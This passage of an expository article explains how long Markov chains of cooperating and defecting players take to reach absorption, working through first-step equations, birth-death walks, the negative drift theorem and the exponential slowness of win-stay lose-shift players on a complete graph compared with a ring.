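# Exponentially long absorption times in Markov chains of cooperation and defection

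## Absorption times and how they are calculated

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use Markov chains to model populations in which players meet, cooperate or defect, collect payoffs and then change their behaviour. The state of the chain is the list of who currently cooperates or, in simpler models, the number of cooperators.

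Many of these models contain absorbing states, which the chain can never leave. If players only ever copy one another, for example, a population of defectors stays that way because there is no cooperator to copy. A finite chain of this kind is often certain to reach an absorbing state eventually. This can take just a few steps per player, or it can take exponential time, meaning at least c to the power n steps, where n is the number of players and c is a constant greater than 1. With c = 2 and a hundred players, a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years. Nobody could observe absorption on that timescale, so it is more useful to know how the population behaves beforehand.

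### A chain with four states

In an example with three players, the state is the number of cooperators, from 0 to 3. At each step the number goes up or down by one, depending on a fair coin toss that stands in for the players' actual behavior. A downward toss at 0 leaves the number at 0. Once the number reaches 3, it no longer changes.

A transition probability is the chance of going from one given state to another in a single step. Here it is 1/2 from state 1 to state 2, from state 1 to state 0, and from state 0 to itself. State 3 is absorbing because its transition probability to itself is 1. The absorption time is the number of steps until the chain first reaches an absorbing state. It varies randomly from run to run and has no upper limit. Starting from state 0, one run in eight takes only three steps.

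The chain is certain to reach 3. From any state, three heads in a row are enough, so the chance of getting there within the next three steps is always at least 1/8. The chance of not having arrived is therefore at most 7/8 after three steps, (7/8)² after six and (7/8)³ after nine, and it tends to 0. *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter in a LibreTexts online textbook, gives this argument for every finite chain in which each state has some route to an absorbing state. Let m be a number of steps within which the chain can reach an absorbing state from any starting state, and let f be the largest chance, over all starting states, that it fails to do so. Since f is below 1, the chance of not arriving within km steps is at most f to the power k, which tends to 0 as k grows. Adding up these chances also shows that the expected time is finite and at most m/(1 − f). For the four-state chain this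 bound is 24 steps, and the actual expected time from state 0 is 12.

With 20 players, the bound is off by far more than a factor of two. For a fair coin, the same argument bounds the expected time by 20 · 2^20, or about 21 million steps, while the true figure is 420. If the coin sends the number up only one time in three, the bound is about 70 billion and the true figure about 6.29 million. If it sends the number up two times in three, the bound is about 66,500 and the true figure 57. The proof of absorption is therefore nearly worthless as an estimate of the time, because it counts only an unbroken run to the end, which is very unlikely whether the chain is quick or slow.

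### First-step equations

The exact expected time comes from looking one step ahead. Write t(i) for the expected number of steps to absorption from state i. One step goes by in any case, and then the chain has ahead of it the expected time of whatever state it has landed in. So t(i) equals 1 plus the average of t over the possible next states, with t = 0 at an absorbing state. The lecture notes Lancaster University's *Markov chains* prove this as a theorem about the expected time to reach any chosen state. For the four-state chain the equations are:

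t(0) = 1 + ½ t(0) + ½ t(1)

t(1) = 1 + ½ t(0) + ½ t(2)

t(2) = 1 + ½ t(1)

The top equation gives t(0) = t(1) + 2. Putting that into the middle equation gives t(1) = t(2) + 4, and the bottom equation then gives t(2) = 6. The expected absorption times from states 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 12, 10 and 6 steps.

The same calculation has a matrix form. Let Q be the table of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states only, and I the identity matrix. The entries of Q to the power k are the chances of being in each non-absorbing state after k steps. Summing these over all k gives the expected number of visits to each state, and the sum I + Q + Q² + … equals the inverse of I − Q. This inverse is the fundamental matrix, N. For the four-state chain it is:

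| Start | Expected visits to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The row totals are the expected absorption times, because every step before absorption is a visit to some non-absorbing state. The individual entries show how that time is divided among the states.

A chain with two absorbing states needs one further calculation, to find the probability of ending in each. In an example from LibreTexts, a man walks at random until he reaches home at corner 0 or a bar at corner 4. From corners 1, 2 and 3, he takes an average of 3, 4 and 3 steps. Multiplying N by the matrix of one-step probabilities of entering each absorbing state shows that, from corner 1, he ends at home with probability 3/4. In models of copying, the two absorbing states are all-cooperate and all-defect.

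Inverting the matrix gives the expected absorption time in principle, but n players who each cooperate or defect can form 2^n different lists of cooperators, so for 20 players the matrix already has over a million rows. Even where a computer can invert the matrix for one n, the resulting number does not show how the time grows with n.

### Chains that move one step at a time

Absorption times are much easier to calculate when only the number of cooperators matters and only one player changes at a time. The chain is then a birth-death chain, meaning that its states are whole numbers and it moves by at most one at each step. It moves up from k with probability p(k) and down with probability q(k). To get from 0 to n, the chain has to pass through every number in between, so the expected time is h(0) + h(1) + ... + h(n − 1), where h(k) is the expected time to get from k to k + 1.

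One step goes by. With chance p(k) the chain has arrived. With chance q(k) it has dropped to k − 1, and it first has to get back to k, which takes h(k − 1) on average, and then needs h(k) all over again. Otherwise it has stayed put and still needs h(k). So

h(k) = 1 + q(k) · [h(k − 1) + h(k)] + [1 − p(k) − q(k)] · h(k),

and collecting the h(k) terms leaves

h(k) = 1/p(k) + (q(k)/p(k)) · h(k − 1), with h(0) = 1/p(0).

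Whether such a chain is slow depends mostly on the ratio q(k)/p(k). Where the ratio is 2, each step up takes more than twice as long as the step before it. Applying the recursion repeatedly multiplies the ratios together, so a stretch of states with ratios of at least r, for some r above 1, multiplies the time by at least r for every state in the stretch. If the stretch covers a fixed share of all n states, the time is exponential in n. If it covers only five states however large n becomes, and the ratios there stay below some fixed limit, it multiplies the time by at most a constant factor.

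Antal and Scheuring use this structure to include payoffs in the calculation in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. Their model is a Moran process. The population has a fixed size N, and at each step one individual, chosen in proportion to fitness, produces a copy that replaces another individual. The ratio of the chances of moving down and up equals the ratio of the two types' fitnesses, so the game's payoffs enter the product directly. If both types are always equally fit, every ratio is 1, and a single newcomer's type, when it takes over the population, takes N(N − 1) steps on average to do so. Antal and Scheuring call a game slow if it takes longer than this and fast if it takes less time, so a slow game need not take exponential time.

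### One walk, three coins

A more general walk has states 0 to n, starts at 0 and stops at n. Each step depends on a coin toss with a fixed chance of heads. The walk moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, except that tails at 0 leaves it at 0. The four-state chain is this walk with a fair coin and n = 3. The drift is the average change in one step, given the present state. At every state between 0 and n, it equals the chance of heads minus the chance of tails. The drift is +1/3 if the chance of heads is 2/3, zero if the coin is fair, and −1/3 if the chance of heads is 1/3.

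With the favourable coin, the recursion is h(k) = 3/2 + ½ h(k − 1). The first three rungs take 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625 steps on average, and later rungs approach 3. The closed form is h(k) = 3 − 3/2^(k+1), so all n rungs together take 3n − 3(1 − 2^−n) steps on average.

With a fair coin, the recurrence is h(k) = 2 + h(k − 1). The rungs take 2, 4, 6, 8, ... steps on average, so n rungs take n(n + 1) steps in total.

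With the unfavourable coin, the recurrence is h(k) = 3 + 2h(k − 1). The values of h(k) for k = 0 to 4 are 3, 9, 21, 45 and 93 steps, and the general formula is h(k) = 3(2^(k+1) − 1). Summing from k = 0 to n − 1 gives a total of 6(2^n − 1) − 3n steps.

| Chance of heads | Expected time from 0 to n | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3n − 3(1 − 2^−n) | 27 | 57 | 117 |
| 1/2 | n(n + 1) | 110 | 420 | 1,640 |
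| 1/3 | 6(2^n − 1) − 3n | 6,108 | 6.29 million | 6.6 trillion |

The doubling in the bottom row follows from the chance of heads, which is 1/3. The walk climbs from k only when it tosses heads, so it needs three tosses at k on average. Two of these are tails, and each sends the walk down to k − 1, from which it must climb back to k. The expected number of tosses to climb from k to k + 1 is therefore three plus twice the expected number to climb from k − 1 to k.

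The absorption time can also be worked out by treating each departure from 0 as an attempt, which succeeds if the walk reaches n before it returns to 0. For this coin, the formula in Antal and Scheuring gives the chance of success as 1 divided by 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1), which is 1/(2^n − 1). For n = 20 that is about one in a million, and each additional state roughly halves the chance, so the walk needs about twice as many attempts. It takes three tosses on average to leave 0 and about three more to fall back. Multiplying these six tosses by 2^n − 1, the average number of attempts, gives the leading term of the formula for the absorption time.

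Starting near the end does not help much. From n − 1, one step below the end, the expected time is still 3(2^n − 1), which is half the expected time from 0, up to a small correction. Two times out of three the toss moves the walk down, and from there it most likely falls to the bottom and has to start again. The bottom is a metastable state, meaning that the chain stays near it for a very long time before leaving, even though it is not absorbing.

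*How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) applies the recursion in reverse to a search method from computer science. The method flips one random bit of a string at a time, always keeps an improvement, and keeps a worsening with probability 1/α. The goal is a string of n ones. When many zeros remain, improvements are common and the search progresses quickly. At about n/(α + 1) zeros, improvements and accepted worsenings are equally likely, and with fewer zeros the search tends to drift away from the goal. The search reaches this balance point within about n ln n steps, and the remainder takes about α · e^(n/α) steps. With n = 1,000 and α = 100, these leading terms give about 6,900 steps for the first 990 or so correct bits and 2.2 million for the last ten. The paper also finds that, when the drift away from the goal is strong enough, a search with one wrong bit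 left takes almost as long as one that starts at the balance point.

A chain can be slow even if its drift changes sign, as long as the drift points away from absorption in enough of the states. An older example is the urn model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest introduced in 1907. Put n balls in two urns and at each step move one random ball to the other urn. With k balls in the left urn, the chance of gaining one is (n − k)/n and the chance of losing one is k/n. The drift is towards an even split, and it is almost nil near that split and strongest at the extremes. If the left urn holds all balls but one, the expected time until it holds all of them is 2^n − 1 steps, or about a million for 20 balls. Mixtures of cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game last for a similar reason.

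### Means and typical runs

All these figures are expected times, that is, averages over many runs. Some results about slow games bound the expected time, and others give a bound that holds with high probability, meaning with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

An upper bound on the mean absorption time gives an upper bound, larger by some factor, for nearly all runs. For example, at most one run in a hundred can take a hundred times the mean or longer, because otherwise those runs alone would push the mean above its actual value. A lower bound that holds for nearly all runs also gives a lower bound on the mean. If 99% of runs take at least a million steps, the mean is at least 990,000 steps.

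A huge mean absorption time does not imply that a typical run is long. Suppose a chain reaches its absorbing state on the first step with probability 1 − 2^−n, and otherwise enters a trap from which absorption takes another 4^n steps on average. Its mean absorption time is 1 + 2^n. For n = 20, the mean is over a million steps, but all but about one run in a million end after a single step. Anyone who simulated this chain a thousand times would almost certainly conclude, correctly for practical purposes, that absorption is immediate.

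Actual games are less extreme, but the mean can still be a poor summary. Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, calculated the whole distribution of takeover times for ten newcomers in a population of 100. In their examples the distributions were so broad and lopsided that the mean was not very informative, and for some purposes they recommend the median. They also note that the number of operations in their exact calculation grows like N³, while direct simulation can take exponentially long, either because the takeover almost never happens or because each run is so slow.

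For the walk against the drift, the mean is a fair guide to how long a run lasts. *Abrupt Convergence and Escape Behavior for Birth and Death Chains* (Barrera, Bertoncini and Fernández, 2009) proves that the time divided by its mean tends to an exponential law as the climb gets longer, so the chance that a run lasts more than x times the mean tends to e^−x. This happens because the walk returns to 0 far more quickly than it escapes, and from 0 its future has the same distribution as at the start, however long it has already lasted. The exponential law is the only continuous law for waiting times with this lack of memory.

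For n = 20 and the unfavourable coin, half of all runs end within about 4.4 million steps. About one in a hundred ends within 63,000 steps, and another one in a hundred takes more than 29 million. Even the time within which the fastest 1% of runs end grows exponentially with n, because it is a fixed fraction of the mean absorption time, which doubles with each added state.

A cruder argument gives a high-probability bound without any limit theorem. Each attempt succeeds with chance 1/(2^n − 1) and takes at least one step, so the chance of success within the first s steps is at most s/(2^n − 1). For s = 2^(n/2), this chance tends to 0 as n grows, so with high probability the walk takes at least 2^(n/2) steps. This bound is far below the true mean, but it is still exponential. The same argument works for chains whose recursion has no known solution, as long as the chance of success in a single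 attempt can be bounded.

With the favourable coin, Barrera and colleagues show that the time of a walk in the direction of the drift, divided by its mean, tends to 1, so for large n almost every run takes close to 3n steps. They also connect the two cases by showing that the final climb of the slow walk, counted from its last visit to 0, has the same distribution as a descent from the top, counted from its last visit to the top. The final climb is therefore quick. For n = 20 it takes around fifty steps, after millions of steps near the bottom. An observer would see a population that looks settled for a very long time and then changes completely without warning.

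### The payoffs of three games

In game models, the chances of moving up and down come from payoffs. Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* uses the usual notation, in which two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. The order of these four payoffs determines which game is being played.

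| Game | Order of payoffs | Better move against a cooperator | Better move against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | cooperate | defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If cooperation costs the cooperator 0.5 and brings the other player 1, for example, then T = 1, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.5, the values Ashcroft and colleagues use. When the same two players meet repeatedly, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* adds the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could earn at least as much by taking turns exploiting each other as by steady cooperation.

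The snowdrift game is named after a story retold in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*. A snowdrift blocks the road for two people in a car. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the snow takes effort c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the effort and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that person gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, they stay stuck and each gets 0. Each person therefore does best by shovelling only if the other doesn't.

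In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A stag is worth more but takes two hunters. If both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets the payoffs R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and varies T. The game is a stag hunt when T is between 1 and 3, and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3.

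Suppose now that everyone can meet everyone and that players tend to switch to whichever move currently has the higher payoff. When nearly everybody cooperates, most opponents are cooperators, so the direction of the drift depends on which move is better against a cooperator. When nearly everybody defects, it depends on which move is better against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of cooperators therefore drifts downwards at both ends of the chain. In the snowdrift game, it drifts away from both ends, towards a mixture. In the stag hunt, it drifts towards either end when it is near that end.

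In the same game, the drift also depends on the rule players use to change their moves. Under the Pavlov rule, or win-stay lose-shift, players in the prisoner's dilemma repeat their last move after a payoff of T or R and change it after P or S, without comparing the two moves. All-cooperate is then the only absorbing state.

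## Win-stay lose-shift players who all meet one another

Each of n players has a current move, cooperate (C) or defect (D). At each step two players meet, with every pair equally likely, and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of them then applies the Pavlov rule to the payoff. Only three things can happen:

| The pair's moves | Payoffs | Moves afterwards | Change in the number of cooperators |
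|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate (CC) | R and R | both cooperate | 0 |
| one cooperates, one defects (CD) | S and T | both defect | −1 |
| both defect (DD) | P and P | both cooperate | +2 |

All-cooperate is the only absorbing state. If everyone cooperates, every meeting is between two cooperators and nothing changes. Any other state can change, because a lone defector's next opponent switches to defection, and two defectors who meet both switch to cooperation.

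The population can reach full cooperation from any state. If the number of defectors is even, they only need to meet in pairs. If it is odd, a meeting between a cooperator and a defector makes it even, though if everyone defects, two defectors have to meet first. Each of these meetings has a positive probability, so absorption is certain. However, a population of 20 defectors would need ten meetings between defectors in a row, which has a probability of about one in 26 million.

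This certainty depends on the pairs being random. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) cites work by Istrate and colleagues in which an adversary picks the pairs and the game may never converge. For example, with three defectors, the adversary can first pair two of them, which turns both into cooperators. It can then pair the remaining defector with each cooperator in turn, which turns both back into defectors, and repeat this cycle forever.

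### Drift towards an even split

Let x be the fraction of players who cooperate. For large n, two defectors meet with a chance of about (1 − x)², and a cooperator meets a defector with a chance of about 2x(1 − x). The drift in the number of cooperators is therefore

2(1 − x)² − 2x(1 − x) = 2(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

It is positive when fewer than half the players cooperate and negative when more than half do.

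| Fraction cooperating | Chance of +2 | Chance of −1 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.38 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A population of 1,000 defectors takes only about 850 steps to reach 45% cooperation. After that, the number of cooperators fluctuates around 500 with a standard deviation of about 19, so full cooperation is about 26 standard deviations away.

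The drift weakens again close to full cooperation only because most meetings there are between two cooperators and change nothing. Nearly all the meetings that do change something add a defector. With exactly two defectors left among n players, there are one pair of defectors and 2(n − 2) mixed pairs, so the probability that the next change is absorption is 1/(2n − 3), or about one in 2,000 for 1,000 players. Otherwise the two defectors become three.

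The Pavlov rule is known for recovering from mistakes, which Dyer and Mohanaraj list among its strengths. Two players who only ever meet each other do recover. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. When everyone can meet everyone, the two players usually meet different opponents before they can return to cooperating with each other. A single defector among 999 cooperators will almost certainly bring cooperation down to near one half, and this takes on the order of 4,000 steps.

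### From social conventions to a theorem

The process comes from research on artificial agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how agents could settle on a common way of acting without anyone in charge. Their example is factory robots that must choose between two attachment widgets. Either widget will do, but two robots that use different ones face a costly conversion when they join their parts. The robots were built before the widgets existed, so their designer could not have told them which one to use, but could have given them a general rule for choosing moves based on past payoffs.

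Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent switches if the other move has earned it more in total than its current move over the latest m iterations. If an agent remembers only its latest game, the total for the other move is zero, so the agent switches exactly when its latest payoff was negative. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has T = 3, R = 1, P = −2 and S = −3, so the agent switches after P or S and stays after T or R, which is the Pavlov rule.

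They proved that the rule eventually leads to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, under assumptions that include a memory m larger than the number of agents. It also leads to agreement in a coordination game, where two agents each get 1 if they make the same move and −1 if they don't. They proved only a lower bound on how long this takes. If each agent has some fixed chance of starting with either move, no rule that uses just an agent's own history can guarantee a convention in fewer than a constant times n log n steps, roughly because random selection takes this long to pick every agent at least once.

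Shoham and Tennenholtz found in simulations that agents playing the coordination game came close to this bound. The same two theorems apply to the prisoner's dilemma, but the rule was so slow there that they judged it "useless for most practical applications" and spent the rest of the paper on coordination.

*The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions* (Kittock, 1994) extended an earlier framework by limiting which agents could interact. Kittock also simulated Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift) players in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Dyer and Mohanaraj, the time to full cooperation appeared to be polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n) on a ring and exponential on the complete graph, where everyone can meet everyone. Simulations are weak evidence of exponential growth because such growth limits them to small populations, where a high power of n can look much the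 same.

Dyer, Goldberg and colleagues (2000) proved both conjectures in a report that became the journal article *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2002). Absorption is fast on the ring, but on the complete graph it takes at least c^n steps for some constant c above 1. In *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees*, Mossel and Roch quote this theorem with c = 1.1 and with high probability, though the report gives no value for c. They also extend the theorem to other well-connected networks.

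Mossel and Roch conclude that where convergence is slow, one should expect the system to stagnate in a metastable state in which a sizeable fraction of agents defect. With Shoham and Tennenholtz's payoffs, if half the agents defect, the average payoff is −0.25 per player per game, compared with 1 under full cooperation. A quarter of meetings give each player 1, a quarter give each −2, and in the rest one player gains 3 and the other loses 3.

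A guarantee of eventual success doesn't limit how long it takes. *Asymetric Pavlovian Populations* (Bournez, Chalopin and colleagues, 2011), a later paper on the computing power of very simple agents that interact in pairs, uses a standard definition under which a population computes an answer if all agents settle on it after finitely many meetings, even if this takes longer than the age of the universe.

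Cooperation is slow to emerge here because defectors, when rare, mostly meet cooperators. Each such meeting adds a defector, while only a meeting between two defectors removes any. Dyer and Mohanaraj find the slowness unsurprising, since natural selection is known to favour defection in populations without any network structure. That does not really explain the Pavlov process, which involves no selection, since players do not compare payoffs, copy one another or reproduce.

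### Crossing from 61% to 70%

The recursion for birth-death chains does not work for this process, because the number of cooperators can rise by two and skip a state. Dyer and colleagues instead consider the range from 0.61n to 0.7n cooperators, which the population has to cross to reach full cooperation, and show that each attempt to cross it almost always fails.

Inside the stretch, the chances of moving up and down change with every step. The proof compares the population with a simpler walk whose chances stay the same:

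| | Up by 2 | No change | Down by 1 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walk | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| The population at 61% | 0.152 | 0.372 | 0.476 | −0.172 |
| The population at 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.24 |

Throughout the stretch, the population is less likely than the walk to move up and more likely to move down, so if the walk rarely gets across, the population does so even more rarely. To make this precise, let a single random number u between 0 and 1 decide both moves at each step. The walk moves up if u is below 0.16 and down if u is above 0.65. The population moves up if u is below its own, smaller chance of moving up. It moves down if u is above a threshold of at most 0.58, which is 1 minus its chance of moving down. So whenever the population moves up, the walk does too, and whenever the walk moves down, so does the population. If they start level, the walk is never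 below the population while the population remains in the stretch. Probabilists call this stochastic domination.

It remains to bound the chance that the walk ever climbs L states above its starting point. Look for a number z above 1 such that z raised to the walk's position stays the same on average from one step to the next. This requires

0.16z² + 0.49 + 0.35/z = 1,

and the solution is z ≈ 1.061. Start the walk at position 0, where the quantity equals 1, and stop it if it reaches L. The average can never exceed 1. But every run that reaches L contributes at least z^L, so the fraction of runs that do so is at most 1/z^L.

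The stretch is 0.09n states long, and 1.061^0.09 is about 1.005, so an attempt succeeds with probability at most about 1.005^(−n), up to a constant factor. The factor is needed because a jump of two can carry the population one state past the start of the stretch. The bound is about one in 200 for 1,000 players and less than one in 10^23 for 10,000.

After a failed attempt, the population is back below 61% cooperators and has to start again. As with the walk against the drift, the chance of success within s steps is at most s times the chance of success in a single attempt. For s = 1.002^n, this product tends to 0 as n grows, so a population that starts with at most 61% cooperators will, with high probability, take at least 1.002^n steps to succeed.

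That base is only slightly above 1, and the numbers in the proof are clearly not meant to be tight. A drift of −0.03 is much weaker than the population's actual drift, and the stretch covers less than a fifth of the distance from an even split to full cooperation. This looseness doesn't matter because the theorem requires only some base above 1.

### The negative drift theorem

Computer scientists use the same kind of argument to show that a randomised search method is slow, and they have a general theorem for it. It goes back to a 1982 paper by Bruce Hajek. Oliveto and Witt (2012), in *Erratum*, give a version with conditions that are easy to check. Let X be the distance from the target, here the number of defectors, and consider a stretch from b down to a, of length ℓ = b − a. The theorem has two conditions:

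1. Whenever X is between a and b, its average change in one step is at least ε, for some fixed ε above 0. The process drifts away from the target.
2. Whenever X is above a, the chance of a jump of size j or more, in either direction, is at most r/(1 + δ)^j for every j, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The factor r may grow with ℓ, but more slowly than ℓ/log ℓ.

Then, for some constant c > 0, the probability that a process starting at b or beyond reaches a within 2^(cℓ/r) steps is exponentially small in ℓ/r.

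The Pavlov process satisfies both conditions between 30% and 39% defectors, the same interval as before. In this interval, the number of defectors grows by at least 0.17 per step on average. No jump is larger than 2, so δ = 1 and r = 4 suffice. Since ℓ is 0.09n, the time is exponential in n. *Drift Analysis* (2017) states the theorem directly for intervals whose ends are fixed fractions of n.

The stretch must stop short of full cooperation, where the drift falls to zero. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) notes that the strength of the drift must not depend on the length of the stretch. It also mentions a variant for processes with bounded steps that allows drift of any strength, though its guarantee weakens as the drift does.

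Oliveto and Witt's proof is close to the calculation with z, with e^λ in place of z for a small positive number λ. Let Δ be the change in X in one step. The average of e^(−λΔ) is 1 minus λ times the drift, plus a remainder of order λ². The drift is at least ε and the limit on jumps bounds the remainder, so the average is below 1 for small enough λ. Hajek's theorem then bounds the chance of crossing within L steps by L times e^(−λℓ), times two factors that stay small by comparison.

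Jumps towards the target must be limited, because a process that drifts away but has a decent chance of leaping straight to the target at every step will soon arrive. Jumps away from the target must be limited too, which is less obvious, and Oliveto and Witt's original theorem had no such limit. Their erratum corrects this and gives a counterexample. A process starts at distance n from the target. At each step it moves one closer with probability 1 − e^(−n), and otherwise jumps 2e^n further away. The average change is at least 1 away from the target, yet the process almost certainly walks straight there in n steps. With n = 20, it fails to do so less than once in 20 million runs, because the drift comes entirely from a jump of nearly a billion that almost never happens. As far as Oliveto and Witt could tell, earlier applications of the theorem still held after the correction, though some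 needed a few additional arguments.

### Exact times for small populations

The theorem leaves open how long absorption takes in a population of a given size. For small populations, the first-step equations give the answer. With four players there are six possible pairs, and t(k) is the expected number of steps from k cooperators:

t(0) = 1 + t(2)

t(1) = 1 + ½ t(0) + ½ t(3)

t(2) = 1 + ⅔ t(1) + ⅙ t(2)

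t(3) = 1 + ½ t(2) + ½ t(3)

The top equation gives t(0) = t(2) + 1 and the bottom one gives t(3) = t(2) + 2. Substituting both into the equation for t(1) gives t(1) = t(2) + 2.5, and the equation for t(2) then gives t(2) = 16. The expected times from 0, 1, 2 and 3 cooperators are 17, 18.5, 16 and 18 steps. A group of three cooperators and one defector takes longer on average to reach full cooperation than a group of four defectors.

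The same equations for larger groups have these solutions:

| Players | From all-defect | From a single defector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | about 518 | about 485 |
| 20 | about 47,700 | about 46,100 |

Doubling the population from 10 to 20 multiplies the absorption time by 92. The starting state makes hardly any difference. With 20 players, absorption takes 13 fewer steps from an even split than from all-defect, and about 3% less time from a single defector than from all-defect.

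The last step to full cooperation always removes two defectors at once, so it can only happen when exactly two are left and they meet each other. With 20 players, the chance that those two are the pair that meets is 1 in 190. The population therefore spends an average of 190 steps with exactly two defectors before it reaches full cooperation, which is only 0.4% of the expected absorption time. The absorption time is long mostly because the population rarely gets down to two defectors.

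### The growth rate

Extending the interval argument gives an estimate of how fast these times grow for large n. The calculation divides the whole way from x = 1/2 to x = 1 into many narrow stretches and uses the population's actual chances in each, instead of using one stretch with one set of chances. This is a standard calculation in the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely events. The estimate is not part of Dyer and colleagues' theorem, and it would need further work on the error terms to be a proof.

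At a given x, the condition that z to the power of the position stays the same on average becomes

(1 − x)²(z² − 1) + 2x(1 − x)(1/z − 1) = 0.

Dividing by 1 − x gives (1 − x)(z² − 1) + 2x(1/z − 1) = 0. One solution is z = 1, which is of no use. Dividing by z − 1 removes it and leaves

z² + z = 2x/(1 − x).

This has one positive solution for each x. It is the factor by which each additional cooperator reduces the chance of success:

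| Fraction cooperating | z |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 3.77 |
| 0.99 | 13.6 |

There is no resistance when half the players cooperate, but at 99% cooperation each further cooperator makes success nearly 14 times less likely. For comparison, the walk in the proof has z = 1.061 throughout.

Multiplying these factors over all states from n/2 to n gives the number of attempts the population needs, at least roughly. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and for large n that sum is close to n times the integral of ln z from x = 1/2 to x = 1. To work it out, use z as the variable. Since 1 − x = 2/(z² + z + 2), integration by parts turns the integral into

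∫ 2/(z(z² + z + 2)) dz, from z = 1 to infinity,

which equals ln 2 − arctan(√7/3)/√7, or about 0.693 − 0.273 = 0.420. The absorption time therefore grows roughly like e^(0.42n), or 1.52^n.

By this estimate, going from 10 to 20 players should multiply the time by 67, but the exact figure is 92. The estimate leaves out factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. Including them, by estimating the share of time that the population spends with exactly two defectors, gives an expected time of approximately 2√(πn) · e^(0.42(n − 1)). This formula gives 491 steps for 10 players and 46,300 for 20, which are 5% and 3% below the exact values. For 100 players it gives about 4 · 10^19 steps, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 1,300 years.

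The integral also shows that the last steps toward full cooperation are the hardest. The stretch from 90% to full cooperation contributes 0.19 of the total of 0.42, whereas the stretch from 61% to 70% contributes only 0.037. The growth rate therefore depends on what level of cooperation counts as success. *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks* (Delgado, 2002) reports that Kittock measured the time until 90% of agents in the coordination game made the same move. Applying this standard to the Pavlov players would lower the growth rate to about 1.26^n. For 100 players, this makes the exponential factor more than a hundred million times smaller, but the time still grows exponentially with n.

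## The same players on a ring, and what happens when they forgive less

Suppose the n players sit in a circle and each can meet only the two players beside them. The interaction graph, the network whose edges link players who can meet, is then a ring with n edges. The rest of the model is unchanged, so at each step the two players joined by a random edge play one round and apply the Pavlov rule. *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* proves that the ring reaches full cooperation in O(n log n) steps, meaning at most a constant times n log n, whereas the same players need exponential time on the complete graph.

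The difference is small when there are few players. For four players starting from all-defect, the first-step equations give an expected time of 10 steps on the ring and 17 on the complete graph.

### Runs of defectors

Defectors on a ring form runs of neighbours with cooperators on either side. A run of ℓ defectors touches ℓ + 1 edges. The two at its ends each join a defector to a cooperator, and a game on either one lengthens the run by one. The other ℓ − 1 each join two defectors, and a game on any of them turns both players into cooperators, which shortens the run, splits it in two or, if it was only a pair, removes it.

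A lone defector can therefore only become a pair. Of the three edges that touch a pair, two extend it to a run of three and one removes it. When only one pair is left on the ring, the next change has a one in three chance of being absorption, compared with about one in 2,000 on the complete graph with 1,000 players. The chance is higher on the ring because a new defector always appears next to the one that produced it, so the two may soon play each other.

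This doesn't yet prove that the ring is fast. In a run of ℓ defectors, the two edges at the ends each add one defector when played, and the ℓ − 1 edges inside each remove two, so the changes sum to 4 − 2ℓ. On average, long runs shrink, pairs stay the same size, and lone defectors increase in number. A ring of scattered lone defectors therefore tends to gain defectors at first, so their number is not a reliable measure of progress.

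### A better measure of progress

Dyer and colleagues solve this with a potential function, which assigns a number to every state. It is zero only at full cooperation, and it falls on average at every step until then. Theirs is

the number of defectors + 27/14 for each run + 4/7 for each lone defector − 4/7 for each pair.

A lone defector thus has weight 1 + 27/14 + 4/7 = 49/14, and a pair has weight 2 + 27/14 − 4/7 = 47/14. A run of ℓ ≥ 3 defectors has weight ℓ + 27/14. The potential of a state is the sum of the weights of its runs.

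The extra weight on lone defectors and the reduced weight on pairs make the step from one defector to two count as progress. A lone defector has to become a pair before it can disappear, so a pair is closer to full cooperation even though it has more defectors.

The charge c for each run, the surcharge s on lone defectors and the discount b on pairs have to satisfy several conditions at once.

- A pair weighs less than a lone defector only if s + b is above 1. Here it is 8/7.
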